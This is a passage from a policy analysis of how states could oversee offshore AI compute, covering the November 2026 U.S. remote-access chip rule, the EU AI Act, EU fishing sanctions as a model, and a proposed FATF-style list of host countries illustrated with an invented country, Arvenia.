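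### Which countries host chips for training

Most of the world's advanced AI clusters are in the United States and China, but some other countries host chips fit for training. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, 2024) mapped these countries by checking which chips the largest American and Chinese cloud companies offered in each one. "Compute North" countries had chips powerful enough for training, while "Compute South" countries had only older ones better suited to running models. Most of the world was a "Compute Desert" with no AI chips in these public clouds.

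That map is now old and omits private clusters and government supercomputers. Three European supercomputers with H100-generation chips show how many countries could pass a lower threshold. The times hold if the whole machine works on one job at 40% of peak speed.

| Supercomputer | Country | Main chips | Days to 10^25 | Days to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | United Kingdom | 5,448 | 53 | 531 |
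| Alps | Switzerland | 10,752 | 27 | 269 |
| JUPITER | Germany | about 24,000 | 12 | 121 |

Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and the UAE also belong in the training group, or soon will, because foreign AI firms rent or are building large sites there. These countries could usefully install power meters and require operators to report long jobs. In the United States and China, the host state is usually also the companies' home state, so its own regulators would have to do the inspecting.

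A country with only older or scattered chips has little reason to look for large training runs. But it can still host a dangerous model trained elsewhere, and running a model is no longer a minor use of compute. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *More compute, more capability* that AI agents can solve harder tasks when they have more compute. For such a country, knowing the customer and being able to cut off one tenant without shutting down the whole site matter more than detecting training.

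## Chip exports and market access as penalties

A detained ship earns nothing until its owner repairs it, so the owner loses money every day and knows exactly how to stop the loss. A foreign government cannot detain a data center in Johor, because the data center never leaves Malaysian territory. But that government may be able to block the next shipment of chips, or bar tenants from selling what they build there to customers in its market.

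Losing access to chips or markets would hurt a host state mainly by reducing its future business. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), and more than half of its approved projects are not yet running. On November 17, 2026, a day after the United States announced new limits on chip exports, shares in the Malaysian company MN Holdings fell as much as 19% during trading, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). One day's trading is weak evidence of lasting harm, but investors clearly thought the limits could hurt Malaysia.

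### The U.S. rule of November 2026

The new limits closed a gap that the U.S. Commerce Department had left open for years. In 2009 and again in 2014, the department held that renting out computing power was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it could not have bought. Buying them through a foreign subsidiary would still have required a license, because the requirement covered subsidiaries of Chinese companies wherever they operated. Commerce confirmed this in May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

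The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, sets out the new rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule creates two separate license requirements.

| | Remote-access license | Five-country license |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Overseas data centers in any country | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil |
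| What requires a license | Supplying chips to a data center that provides significant computing power to companies from Macau or countries under a U.S. arms embargo | Shipping advanced chips to one of these countries, or transferring them within it |
| Main exception | Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media | Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, subject to reporting |

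The embargoed countries include China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, so a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba is covered. Commerce will decide applications for remote-access licenses case by case.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The limit is therefore about 760 H100s, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. At 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s could perform 2.3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days. The rule is fairly strict, since that is less than a quarter of the training compute at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

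Chips in "linked data centers," which share their work over a network, count together toward the limit. But a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of several unrelated operators without any operator needing a license. Bank-style checks have the same problem with split jobs.

### What an operator has to check

Suppose a Malaysian operator buys 5,000 B200s for European customers and a year later rents 1,000 of them to a company in Singapore. If that company's ultimate parent is Chinese, the change of use requires a license even though the chips have not moved. The operator needs the license even if it had no part in the original export, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

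The operator therefore has to find out who owns its customers, directly and indirectly, as do chip exporters and foreign chip factories. The license requirement depends on "knowledge" of the prohibited use, but in U.S. export law this includes being aware that the use is highly probable and deliberately avoiding the facts, so an operator can't protect itself by not asking questions. A host state might still try to protect itself this way under the Corfu Channel judgment.

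The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and the public can comment until January 19, 2027. Data centers that already provided this much computing power to covered companies have until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. Those that don't may "face future export restrictions."

The remote-access requirement applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, so it does not appear to cover data centers in the United States, such as one in Virginia that rents chips to a Chinese company. American investigators could easily investigate such a company, which may justify the different treatment. But Malaysian operators could reasonably complain that the rule protects their American competitors.

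### Reactions in Asia and the United States

*Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Singapore's ministries said they were studying the rule and asking U.S. officials how to secure "trusted access" for Singapore companies. The ministries added that Singapore did not condone companies using their ties to the country to evade other countries' laws. The home affairs ministry had already complained that American investigators gave it little help with its own inquiry into server sales. Garekar expects a two-tier market in Singapore, in which local operators need licenses for new chips while Amazon, Microsoft and Google do not.

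Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data center operators to comply. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that he was seeking clarification from the US government and would notify all 117 approved projects once the US government officially communicated the requirements. *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) reports that customs and enforcement agencies would help check whether anyone had illegally re-exported chips.

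On November 12, four days before the rule, Johari said that Malaysia was considering a law to let the government monitor data centers and their use of advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). This step was more important than passing on an American notice, because the government could use such a law to learn who uses Malaysia's data centers, which it would not learn from passing on the notice. The rule came too late to have prompted the idea, which probably came from the Megaspeed scandal and the prospect of new export controls.

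In the United States, some critics objected to how the government made the rule. Commerce announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen that happen with one of the bureau's rules. *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026), from a small news site, criticizes Commerce for calling the five countries risky without publishing its evidence on each one.

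The law firm Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the 12-million limit and on how Commerce will count linked sites. It also calls some of the rule's assertions about the legality of past remote access "contestable," which matters to operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 positions.

### Operator or host state?

Under the remote-access requirement, the operator has a defined duty and loses its supply of chips if it fails to meet it. The operator can find most of the facts it needs in its own records or by asking the customer. The host government has no part in the process.

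Under the rule, the Commerce Department will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the export control system. The Commerce secretary can also add countries to the list of five after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. These penalties would be serious, since import restrictions could hit industries unrelated to computing.

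But this kind of threat is a poor way to make a government do something specific. The rule's summary does not define what counts as tolerating evasion or explain how a country could defend itself. The five countries have no published list of reforms that would end their license requirement, whereas Monaco had six tasks and regular reviews when the FATF grey-listed it. Malaysia could pass a strict monitoring law and still not know whether its companies would get chips more easily.

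### The country tiers of 2025

An earlier U.S. rule dealt with host states more directly. The Biden administration released the AI Diffusion Rule on January 13, 2025, a week before leaving office. The rule divided countries into three groups.

| Group | Examples | Treatment of advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 18 close partners | Japan, Germany, United Kingdom | Almost no limits |
| Most other countries | Malaysia, Singapore, UAE, Saudi Arabia, Brazil | A cap of about 50,000 H100-class chips per country for 2025 to 2027, with exceptions |
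| Countries under a U.S. arms embargo, and Macau | China, Russia, Iran | Almost no licenses |

Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count toward the cap, and companies that met security standards could get much larger allowances. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a country could double its cap to 100,000 chips by signing an agreement that aligned its export controls, technology security and clean energy policies with those of the United States. A host state therefore knew what it would gain by accepting specific duties, although many of these duties served American policy. The rule also restricted exports of the most advanced models' weights, according to Jones Day's *New Export Control Rule Regulates Global Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

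A country's group depended more on its relations with Washington than on how well it supervised its data centers. Poland, Portugal and Switzerland were in the middle group. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. It argued that the rule burdened industry and damaged relations with countries given "second-tier" status, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*. The November 2026 rule formally repealed the earlier one, including its controls on model weights. A tenant in Malaysia may now need a license for its chips, but it does not need one under the repealed controls to send a finished model abroad.

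### Terms for the Gulf states

The Trump administration preferred to negotiate with one country at a time. In May 2025 it agreed with the UAE on a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies. According to the White House, the UAE promised to align its security rules with American ones and prevent diversion. It also promised to invest in U.S. data centers at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

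The chips were slow to arrive. In November 2025 Commerce approved the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of two companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements, but Commerce published few details. The UAE and Saudi Arabia are not among the five countries in the November 2026 rule because chip exports to them already required licenses. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule restored the older requirements for the country group that includes both.

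The UAE deal comes closest of the American measures to making a host state accountable. The Emirati government itself made promises, and Washington can hold back later chip shipments if the UAE breaks them. But the promises are weak. The one to match investment does nothing to make data centers safer, and the detailed terms of the security commitments are secret, so outsiders can't judge whether the UAE is keeping them and learn far less than they would from a port inspector's public report on a detained ship.

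### The Remote Access Security Act

Export control law covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. Renting a chip does not fit easily into any of these, so the November rule regulates the supply of chips to a data center and changes in their use. An operator could challenge this approach in court, especially if it acquired its chips before the rule existed.

The Remote Access Security Act would remove most of the doubt by adding remote access to the activities Commerce may control. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the current bill in 2025. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, but it still needs Senate approval. Lawler told Congress that controls on physical exports left China free to use American technology through the cloud, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

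The act would let Commerce regulate a rental without tying the license to a chip's shipment or change of use. It could also let a later administration control remote access for other reasons, such as a customer's plan to develop weapons. But it would regulate the companies involved in the access and give host states no new duty.

### How the EU AI Act reaches models trained abroad

A market state can restrict access to its customers instead of access to chips. The EU AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, regardless of where the company is based or where it trained the model. It also covers foreign companies whose AI systems produce output for use in the EU.

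Suppose an American firm trains a model in Johor with 3 × 10^25 operations and offers it to customers in France. The firm has to appoint a representative in the EU, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Its technical documentation must include the amount of compute used in training and the model's energy consumption. Because the training took more than 10^25 operations, the firm must also notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the systemic risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

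| Date | What took or takes effect |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
| August 2025 | Duties for companies that provide general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| August 2027 | Deadline for models that were on the market before August 2025 |

The act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU moved to postpone many of them until December 2027. The Commission can already demand documents from a model's provider, evaluate the model itself and order the provider to withdraw it from the market. It can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion, about as much as a 100-megawatt data center earns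 in six months.

That is a strong penalty for the tenant, but Malaysia, the host state, would suffer only indirectly if the Commission banned the model. Malaysia also does not have to verify the firm's compute figure. The Commission relies on what the firm tells it and on its own tests of the model.

The EU AI Act exempts some of the most important uses, including systems used only for military or national security purposes, and research and testing before a model goes on the market. A model that a company uses only internally may not count as placed on the market. Firms can also withhold models from the EU market. Meta did so in 2024 with a model that could process images, because it considered the regulatory environment unpredictable.

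### Yellow and red cards for fishing states

The EU has used access to its market against governments before. It is one of the world's largest seafood importers, and in 2010 it began to require a certificate for most wild-caught sea fish. The fishing boat's flag state must confirm on the certificate that the catch was legal. The EU therefore has a reason to examine the government that signs the certificates as well as the boats.

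The process normally has these steps:

1. European Commission officials visit the country and study its fishing laws, boat registry, monitoring and penalties. They discuss any problems with the government informally.
2. If serious problems remain, the Commission issues a formal warning, known as a yellow card, and proposes an action plan. Trade continues.
3. The country usually gets at least six months to improve, and the Commission can extend the period. If the reforms are good enough, it withdraws the card.
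4. If they are not, the Commission issues a red card. EU countries then refuse fish caught by that country's boats.
5. The Council, which represents EU governments, can add the country to a formal list. European boats then have to stop fishing in its waters, and European owners may not move their boats to its flag.

Sri Lanka went through all of these steps. Its boats caught tuna and swordfish on the high seas of the Indian Ocean, but the government could not reliably track the boats and its penalties were too low to deter illegal fishing. The Commission issued a yellow card in November 2012 and a red card in October 2014. By then the EU was buying about €74 million worth of Sri Lankan fish a year. The import ban began in January 2015, after exporters had three months to complete existing contracts.

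A new Sri Lankan government came to power that month. It raised fines, changed how it licensed high-seas fishing boats and fitted about 1,500 of them with satellite trackers. The EU lifted the ban in June 2016, about 17 months after it began.

Sri Lanka's total seafood exports fell by about a third in 2015, to roughly $163 million, and recovered to about $240 million in 2017, according to the country's central bank. The ban is the most likely cause of the fall, given its timing and the importance of the European market. Lower tariffs, which the EU restored for Sri Lankan goods in May 2017, may explain some of the recovery. These figures reflect the economic harm from the ban but do not measure how much illegal fishing it prevented. The trackers are better evidence of that, since they let officials in Colombo see boats that had been out of sight.

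By the end of 2023, the Commission had given yellow cards to more than 25 countries and red cards to seven. Most of these countries thus reformed, or at least kept negotiating, without a ban. The European Court of Auditors concluded in 2022 that the cards had led to useful reforms, but that EU countries varied widely in how well they checked imports.

The EU's yellow and red cards for illegal fishing have worked less well on countries that sell little fish to Europe. The Comoros has had a red card since 2017, and its merchant ships still have one of the worst detention rates in European ports. Improvements can also fade. The EU lifted Panama's yellow card in 2014 but issued another in 2019. Critics also say the EU goes easy on large trading partners, because China has never received a card despite having the world's largest distant-water fishing fleet.

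Fishing cards hold flag states accountable in a way that neither the AI Act nor the November rule holds host states. The government has to sign a certificate, outsiders check whether its certificates are reliable, and its exporters lose money if they are not. Under a similar scheme for AI, the host state would have to confirm a tenant's training records before the tenant could sell the model in Europe. Customs checks would be harder than for fish, because a company could train a model in one country and finish it in another. Fishing officials also had agreed catch limits and licensing rules to apply, and AI training does not yet have an equivalent.

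A ban would also hit every tenant in the host state, including those that had followed the rules, just as the fishing ban hit honest crews. A tenant could respond by training its next model elsewhere. That would make the threat powerful, but it could also punish a host for faults it had no staff to correct.

### The limits of chip leverage

The most basic objection to using chips as a penalty is that the United States alone decides when to apply it. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would deny licenses to export some fairly advanced chips to China and began judging applications case by case (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Two months earlier, as part of a trade truce with China, it had suspended until November 9, 2026, a rule that extended export restrictions to companies owned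 by listed firms (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

ABC News reported that President Trump suggested the Commerce Department may have delayed acting against Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. Host states can see that the same conduct may bring a penalty one year and not the next.

American policy also has a narrower aim than common safety. The November rule restricts China's access to computing power because of its possible military and intelligence uses. It would not stop an American or Brazilian tenant in Johor from training a model that helps people build biological weapons. Unlike port inspectors, who have no commercial interest in the ships they examine, the U.S. government wants American cloud companies to win customers in the countries it regulates. A country may decide who uses its technology, so none of this makes the rule wrong on its own terms, but governments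 that don't share the rule's aims will cooperate only as far as they must.

Export penalties also come too late for chips that are already in place. Washington could fine an operator or put it on the Entity List, but the operator's servers would keep running unless the host state cut the power. Owners replace their chips about every four years, so the pressure builds slowly. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year, a country that received no new chips would have a sixteenth of its former share after four years. That would be a heavy loss for a host that wants to attract frontier developers, but it would not stop a dangerous job that is already running.

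A country could partly avoid the effects of losing access to US chips by buying Chinese ones. By its specifications, Huawei's Ascend 910C has nearly 80% of an H100's speed, though its software is less mature and Nvidia has since released much faster chips. Supply has been a bigger problem. A senior Commerce official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, and that nearly all of them would stay in China. Huawei's production has probably grown since, but a country that needs tens of thousands of good chips quickly would still find it hard to do without Nvidia.

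Malaysia has already come under pressure from both the United States and China. In May 2025 the U.S. Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate U.S. export rules. A few days later a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project with 3,000 of them, and her office withdrew the remarks the next day. Washington could prevail because Malaysia wanted Nvidia's chips far more than Huawei's. If Washington cuts off a host country completely, that country has no access left to lose and a strong reason to buy from China. Similarly, the tankers that European navies boarded ended up under the Russian flag.

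## A country list for hosts of AI compute

The U.S. chip rule of November 2026 threatens countries that tolerate evasion but sets no standard for them to meet. A public list modeled on the FATF's could fix this. Officials from other countries would grade each host state against a published standard, so a listed government would know what it had to change.

### The International AI Organization

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out the fullest proposal of this kind. Governments would create an International AI Organization (IAIO) to certify countries instead of companies. Two of the paper's twelve co-authors worked at Microsoft, whose data centers the scheme would regulate.

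The IAIO would write minimum standards with the help of national regulators. It would then check whether each country had put the standards into law and was able to enforce them. Trager and colleagues suggest that a certified country should require three kinds of license:

- A developer would need a license for any model trained with more than, say, 10^24 operations, and would have to describe the data, training method and hardware in advance.
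- A firm that trains such models would need a license for itself, which would depend partly on its security and its past compliance.
- An operator with more than about 1,000 AI chips would also need one. It would have to turn away unlicensed firms, account for every chip it bought, protect models from theft and report customers who were training frontier models.

Certified countries would refuse to import AI products if any part of the supply chain ran through an uncertified country. They could also stop selling chips to uncertified countries. A certificate would not guarantee a country access to chips, because governments could keep their other export rules.

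A government that punishes another country loses trade, so most governments would rather leave enforcement to others. In the strongest version of the scheme, a country could be certified only if it had written the trade restrictions into its own law. A government that kept trading with an uncertified country would then risk losing its own certificate. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the whole agreement could collapse if a few large markets left.

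The proposal does not quite fit offshore computing. An American firm that trained a model in Johor could sell it in member countries only if Malaysia was certified, so Malaysia would have a strong reason to supervise its data centers. But Trager and colleagues expect home governments to oversee the most advanced firms, which would keep the firms' secrets from foreign officials. In Johor, Malaysian officials have power over the site, not American ones.

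The import ban would also be very hard to apply. If a carmaker used an AI model to design a door, customs officers would have to find out where developers had trained and modified the model. A ban on selling the model itself would be much more practical, and the European Commission already has the power to order one.

Trager and colleagues think the restrictions would probably survive a challenge at the World Trade Organization, provided they reduced the risks from AI. Trade judges would consider how important the goal was, how much the restrictions contributed to it, how much trade they blocked and whether a milder measure was reasonably available. The last point could be a problem, because an importing country could test a model for dangerous abilities instead of rejecting every model trained in the same place.

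### Proposals since 2023

No government has set up the IAIO. Trager and colleagues wanted countries to agree on its structure within six months of a global summit. They pointed out that 52 governments negotiated the founding treaty of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) in about a month in 1944. Britain held an AI summit in November 2023, but no such agreement followed. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter summary by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a few major players could start without the rest.

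According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), international proposals for governing compute are still at the stage of ideas or early negotiation. They also tend to depend on technology that is not yet reliable enough, such as meters built into chips. This is less of a problem for the IAIO because it could begin with licenses and operators' records.

In *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*, Shankar recommends the FATF as a template for the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023. The FATF also began with the G7 and now includes China and Saudi Arabia. Shankar compares national AI safety institutes to the financial intelligence units that analyze suspicious payments. As a penalty, countries might limit access to advanced AI systems or cloud services in places where their use is risky.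 Shankar admits that this would first require much closer agreement within the G7. The penalty would also punish a country for how people use AI there, but a careless host state may do most of its harm elsewhere.

Other proposals would supervise companies or models. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, that would harmonize national rules and might eventually audit data centers. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a U.S.-led body to vet frontier models before release, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*. (FINRA is the private organization that polices American stockbrokers.)

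Political support for some kind of international body grew that autumn. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that more than 20 leaders urged mandatory safety testing, shared incident reports and possibly a UN-backed institution. In October about 400 scientists asked for a body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and to keep a register of serious incidents, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). A month earlier, six companies, including Nvidia, had signed a voluntary White House safety accord with no formal means of enforcement. None of these plans would grade the countries that host data centers.

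*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sorts countries into tiers, and the top tier for cross-border enforcement requires working arrangements for cooperation and for settling disputes. But its indicators of international participation include signing a joint statement and hosting an AI conference since 2024, neither of which requires a government to visit a data center.

### What hosts require now

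Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, provide the best picture of existing rules outside the United States and China. They searched laws, guidelines, strategies and bills for provisions on assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting dangerous uses and reporting serious incidents. By July 30, 2026, they had found 382 such provisions, of which only 22% were in binding law. These are some of the results for countries that host data centers:

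| Host | What the survey found |
|---|---|
| UAE | 32 provisions, only two of them binding, both in the data protection rules of a Dubai financial zone; no duty to report serious incidents |
| Singapore | Detailed methods for testing models, but no binding duty to use them |
| India | Five provisions on reporting incidents, more than any other country outside the EU; one binding provision in all four areas |
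| Brazil | Binding rules for courts, elections and crimes; a general AI bill stuck in committee for over three years |
| South Korea | A binding AI law with a compute threshold, but no channel for reporting serious incidents under it |
| United Kingdom | A government institute that tests frontier models if companies agree |

Six of the 136 provisions on testing are binding, and only two of those, one in the EU and one in South Korea, apply to the company that built the model. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's can act on what it finds. Most rules that mention a test don't define what counts as failing it.

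The survey covers duties concerning AI models, not the permits and customer checks that a host might impose on operators. It leaves out military rules and does not sample Malaysia or Saudi Arabia. It also records what the rules require, not what officials do. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies in Japan treat a ministry's guidance as an order, so a country with no binding law may still have some control.

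Even so, nearly every host in the sample would probably fail the IAIO's standard today. If certified countries then stopped trading AI with all the others, they would have very few partners. A list like the FATF's is a more realistic place to begin, because a country stays in good standing until assessors find serious faults, rather than being excluded until it qualifies. Assessors can therefore start with the largest or most careless hosts.

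### A standard for host states

The FATF published 40 recommendations ten years before it first listed any jurisdiction. Governments have no equivalent for AI, and researchers disagree widely even about which models need supervision. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares the thresholds in several proposals, including those by Miotti and Wasil, Bilge, and the campaign group PauseAI. The last column of the table converts each threshold into the number of Nvidia H100 chips needed to reach it in 29 days at 40% of peak speed.

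| Proposal | Operations | H100 chips for 29 days |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^21 | 1 |
| Bilge | 10^23 | 100 |
| Trager and colleagues | 10^24 | 1,000 |
| PauseAI | 10^25 | 10,000 |

A rule for a single chip differs in kind from a rule for a cluster of 10,000. If governments first had to agree on what size of system the rules should cover and which abilities make a model dangerous, a list of hosts could take a long time to produce.

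They could start with a narrower standard that covers only how a host state supervises its large sites. It might require the following:

1. Operators must identify their customers and the people who own or control them.
2. A named agency can enter the sites, demand records and fine operators.
3. The agency compares each site's reported chips and long jobs with its power use.
4. Operators can cut off one tenant without shutting down the others.
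5. Operators must report serious incidents.

Schwab and colleagues break an incident-reporting duty into four elements: a recipient, a triggering event, a deadline and a penalty for failing to report. Only three provisions in their survey had both a deadline and a penalty, so assessors should check for all four elements.

The most useful feature to borrow comes from the FATF, which grades a country's laws separately from what officials achieve with them. Shipping law adds a duty to investigate when another country reports a problem. Governments that disagree about the dangers of AI could still accept such a standard, because they would not have to decide which models are safe. For the same reason, a host country could pass even if a tenant trained a dangerous model that no law prohibited.

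### Who would do the assessing

The IMO's anonymous audit summaries put little pressure on flag states. The FATF's published evaluations by foreign officials are a better model. Uganda's Financial Intelligence Authority (2025) says that experts from countries that have left the FATF grey list often take part in evaluations and help other countries improve. Officials who had recently set up a data center inspectorate could be just as useful.

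These assessors would often have a conflict of interest. Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and the UAE compete for the same tenants, so an official from one might be inclined to find fault with another. A rule like the one for port inspectors could bar officials of competing hosts from the team, but a country that builds no data centers for foreigners may have few experts to send.

An assessment of host states also should not depend on testing the tenants' models, because the tenants' home state could block the tests. Reuters reported that until October 2026 the Trump administration blocked American AI companies from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models. Assessors examining only how Malaysia checks its operators would need permission from Malaysia alone.

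### Arvenia and its 12 sites

Suppose an invented country, Arvenia, has 12 large data centers. American cloud companies run five, a local company runs four, and AI firms built three for their own use. Inspectors visit each site once and fail it if the operator does not know who its tenants are or cannot cut off a tenant.

The Paris MoU ranks flags by comparing a flag's detentions with what chance would produce if its ships deserved detention 7% of the time. Applied to Arvenia's sites, the same formula gives these results:

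| Inspections in three years | White limit | Black limit | Record needed for the white list | Failures needed for the black list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (one visit per site) | −1.1 | 2.8 | Impossible | 3 |
| 36 (one visit a year) | −0.5 | 5.5 | Impossible | 6 |
| 50 (a visit every eight or nine months) | 0.03 | 7.0 | No failures | 7 |
| 72 (two visits a year) | 1.0 | 9.1 | No failures | 10 |

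With 12 inspections the white limit is negative, so Arvenia could not reach the white list even with a perfect record. This is statistically fair, because a country whose sites deserved to fail 7% of the time would have a 42% chance of passing all 12 inspections (0.93^12). A perfect record counts as better than average only after about 50 inspections.

The formula is no better at identifying a careless host. If Arvenia's sites deserved to fail 20% of the time, almost three times the yardstick, Arvenia would still have a 56% chance of recording fewer than three failures and staying off the black list.

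More visits would help less than the table suggests. Operators tend to repeat their mistakes, so 72 inspections of 12 buildings provide less information than inspections of 72 different buildings. Nobody has inspected enough data centers to know whether 7% is a sensible yardstick. An average would also hide the most important risk, which is that one site could do enormous harm by training a dangerous model for a hidden customer, even if the other 11 were run perfectly.

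Inspection statistics could still be used to rank operators. A cloud company with 60 large sites in 20 countries would have enough inspections to be ranked, and a high failure rate would count against it everywhere, as it does for the private societies that certify ships. Host states have too few frontier sites to be ranked this way, so somebody has to judge them.

There are few enough sites that assessors could visit every one. Suppose they find that Arvenia has a good law on customer checks, but that the customer files at seven of its 12 sites name a shell company and not its owner. The agency that enforces the law has four employees, has inspected two sites and has never fined anyone. A competent team could find these problems in a week, while a ranking formula would need years of data to detect them.

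Political pressure can sway the judgment of peers more easily than it can sway a formula. The FATF limits this with fixed thresholds for sending a country to its review group. A list of AI hosts could do the same, for example by reviewing any country with low grades on two of the standard's five points. It could also publish the evidence behind each grade. Arvenia would go to review because its operators do not know who their customers are and its agency does not enforce the law.

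### Who would do the banks' work

When the FATF lists a country, foreign banks impose much of the penalty. Aviation works similarly. ICAO audits countries and publishes the results, but it cannot ground an airliner. The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if it finds that the country's oversight falls short of ICAO's standards. Trager and colleagues cite research finding that treaties were more likely to achieve their aims when backed by trade measures. This is encouraging, though some of those treaties were themselves about trade.

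For AI, chip sellers are in the best position to take the banks' place, because operators have to keep coming back to them. But a large bank loses little when it drops a small foreign bank, whereas Nvidia would give up billions of dollars in sales. Nvidia is therefore unlikely to treat a listed country more cautiously unless the law requires it to.

Cloud companies could apply stricter customer checks in a listed country, much as banks apply enhanced due diligence. Egan and Heim describe how such checks could work, and they suggest that export rules could also bar sanctioned companies from renting large amounts of compute. But a careful company would lose customers to a local operator that asked fewer questions, unless the host state held both to the same standard.

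Insurers would probably do little at first. A data center's insurance mainly covers the owner's losses from events such as fires and equipment failures, and weak customer checks don't make such events more likely. Insurers' response would change if courts could hold an operator liable for harm done by a tenant it had failed to check. Trager and colleagues want new liability laws to accompany their proposed licenses, which would give insurers a reason to care about the list.

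Lenders reacted to this kind of risk during the Megaspeed affair, when they held up data center deals in Malaysia. A lender depends on the site earning money for years, so it worries about whether the operator will be able to buy its next generation of chips. A published assessment would help lenders distinguish a careless host from one that had only brief bad publicity. It would have less effect on companies like Microsoft and Google, which can pay for much of their building themselves.

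Delays alone could make a listing expensive. Suppose Arvenia has four more 100-megawatt sites planned, and extra checks by chip sellers and lenders delay each one by three months. In the Carnegie Endowment's model of such a site, a year's delay costs $550 million, so a three-month delay would cost roughly $140 million per site, or about $550 million for all four. Keeping records and paying for outside audits at all 16 sites, at $5 million each, would cost $80 million a year.

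Most of the cost of delay would fall on the builders, not on Arvenia's government. The builders could press the government to fix its agency or choose another country before starting construction. Either would put pressure on the government, but only if being listed led to delays. The FATF can rely on thousands of cautious banks to make extra checks. A list of AI hosts would need a few governments to require chip sellers to make them, at least until lenders and insurers had learned to use the list.

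### Getting off the list

Arvenia should receive a short action plan when it is listed, as Monaco did. The plan might require the government to hire 20 inspectors, visit every site within a year, identify the real customers behind the seven sets of files and penalize operators that refuse to cooperate. Assessors would return to check the results.

Nearly all of this comes from the FATF. The main fault in the FATF's process is that the consequences of being listed can continue after a country is removed, as when Monaco remained on the EU's separate list after leaving the FATF's. Governments that attach penalties to a list of AI hosts should agree in advance to lift them when a country leaves the list. Otherwise Arvenia would have less reason to finish its plan.

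The figures behind the country list could be updated every year, as the Paris MoU's are. A country that leaves the FATF grey list may not face another full evaluation for years, and Uganda returned to the grey list little more than two years after leaving it. Annual counts of inspections, fines and unidentified customers would show whether Arvenia's new inspectors were still working.

### Years for a listing, months for a training run

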